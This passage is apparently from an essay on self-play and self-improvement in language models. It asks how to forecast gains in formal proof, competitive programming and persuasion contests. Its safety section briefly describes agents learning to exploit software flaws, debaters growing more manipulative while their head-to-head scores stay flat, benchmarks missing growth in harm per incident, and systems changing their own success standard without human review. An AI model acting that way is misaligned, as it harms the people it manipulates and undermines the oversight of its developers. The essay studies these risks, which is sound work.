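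Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* that once a model matches its human supervisors, their feedback may no longer help it improve, so it will need to generate and evaluate its own training material. They present improvement beyond the human level as a vision, not a result.

Hughes and colleagues argue that any superhuman AI must be open-ended, meaning that it keeps producing things that are both new and learnable to human observers. They think researchers already have the components for such a system and need to combine models trained on human data with methods that search for novelty. Even if superhuman AI must be open-ended, it doesn't follow that self-play will make it so.

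Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language models have no equivalent of self-play. He called self-play a powerful idea and expected language models to get an equivalent, perhaps with one model setting ever harder problems for another to solve. R-Zero and Absolute Zero already do this on a small scale. His remark is more persuasive if it means that nobody has made self-play work as well for language models as it did in Go.

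Sceptics expect gains to level off for several reasons, including the limits of the starting model, which Chae and colleagues stress, and the cycles that Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues expect among skilled players. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, which covers 1,250 papers, finds that nearly all of them improve a system against a fixed standard. It describes open-ended improvement as still limited by the need for outside checks, the risk of collapse and the supply of computing power.

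Most people on both sides would accept that progress in a fixed game eventually ends. They disagree about whether anyone can keep supplying new problems along with reliable ways to check the answers.

### Five questions for a forecaster

A forecaster can make that disagreement more concrete by asking five questions about a particular task. The answers below are judgements based on the evidence so far.

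| Question | Formal proof | Competitive programming | Persuasion contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a verifier? | Yes, a proof checker | Mostly, but tests can miss errors | No, only a judge's opinion |
| How cyclic is the task? | Hardly, since a valid proof stays valid | Hardly, since contestants mainly face problems, not each other | Perhaps very, since a style may beat one rival and lose to another |
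| Does training keep old opponents? | It can store old statements | It can store old problems and tests | It can store old debaters, but the judge may change |
| Can the environment grow? | Yes, but new statements may be pointless | Yes, if new problems come with sound tests | New topics are plentiful, but old tricks may work on all of them |
| Does anyone measure progress outside the game? | Unseen statements written by people | Contests held after training | Whether listeners end up with more accurate beliefs |

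Formal proof is the domain where a forecaster can most reasonably expect long runs of improvement. The Lean experiment by Bailey and colleagues produced such a run, but its fitted curve levelled off with about a third of the statements unproved. A proof checker also cannot verify that a formal statement expresses the intended theorem, or that the theorem matters.

Gains in competitive programming are likely but harder to predict. Lin's programming model collapsed even though an outside program graded its work. Cheng and colleagues' curves predicted mathematics scores well but were less accurate for programming and planning. A forecast for programming should therefore have a wider margin of error. New contests are the best check on it because their problems cannot have appeared in the training data.

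A persuasion contest gives the least reason to expect real capability gains, although its results might look excellent. If two debaters train against each other and a fixed judge picks the winner, they may only learn what that judge likes. The choice of measure also matters for persuasiveness, as Fogelson and colleagues note. Suppose successive models convince 90%, 99% and 99.9% of listeners. The last step adds less than one percentage point, which hardly matters to someone who needs a majority. But for someone who must convince a hundred people in a row, it raises the chance of success from 37% to 90%.

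### What this means for safety

Strategy forecasts have a poor record, which is a safety problem because developers cannot test for a behaviour nobody has thought of. Box surfing was harmless, but the same kind of training could teach agents to exploit flaws in software that people depend on. Keeping the rules fixed does not prevent this. Li and colleagues stop their generated games from altering the code that assigns rewards, which protects the score but does not limit how players may win.

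*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by Lewis Hammond and colleagues (2025), divides the failures of groups of agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. It also warns that a group may develop abilities or goals that none of its members has alone, so a developer who tests agents one at a time could miss them. Training a new opponent against a frozen system, as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo, is one of the few ways to look for weaknesses without knowing in advance what they are.

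Head-to-head results can overstate capability gains when strategies cycle. They can also hide gains when opponents improve together (the Red Queen effect), which is more dangerous. For example, two debaters may each keep winning half their debates even as both become far better at manipulating people. A company that repeated its safety tests only when a new version clearly beat the current one might never repeat them. It should instead test each version against stored opponents and on tasks outside the contest.

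Outside tests can also be falsely reassuring. Fogelson and colleagues point out that a benchmark may measure only how often a model misbehaves, missing any growth in the harm from each incident. If the frequency of misbehaviour halves every year but the damage per incident triples, expected harm rises by 50% a year while the benchmark score steadily improves.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* argues that the greatest danger comes from systems that change their own standard of success without human review. Few of the works it covers describe such systems, but laboratories publish only part of what they do. It also argues that the most neglected area of research is measurement reliable enough for regulators to use.

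### When one method stalls

A stalled self-play method is weak evidence about AI progress as a whole, because developers can also improve models by training on more data, using problems that people have collected, imitating a stronger model, or giving a model more time to work on each answer. In Hex, Jones found that an agent trained with a tenth of the compute could play equally well if it used about 15 times as much search during play. In *GameSmith*, most of the improvement came before self-play began.

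When a new frontier model scores higher, its developer has usually changed several things at once, and the score does not show whether self-play was one of them. Measuring self-play's contribution requires training the same starting model with and without it, using the same amount of compute.
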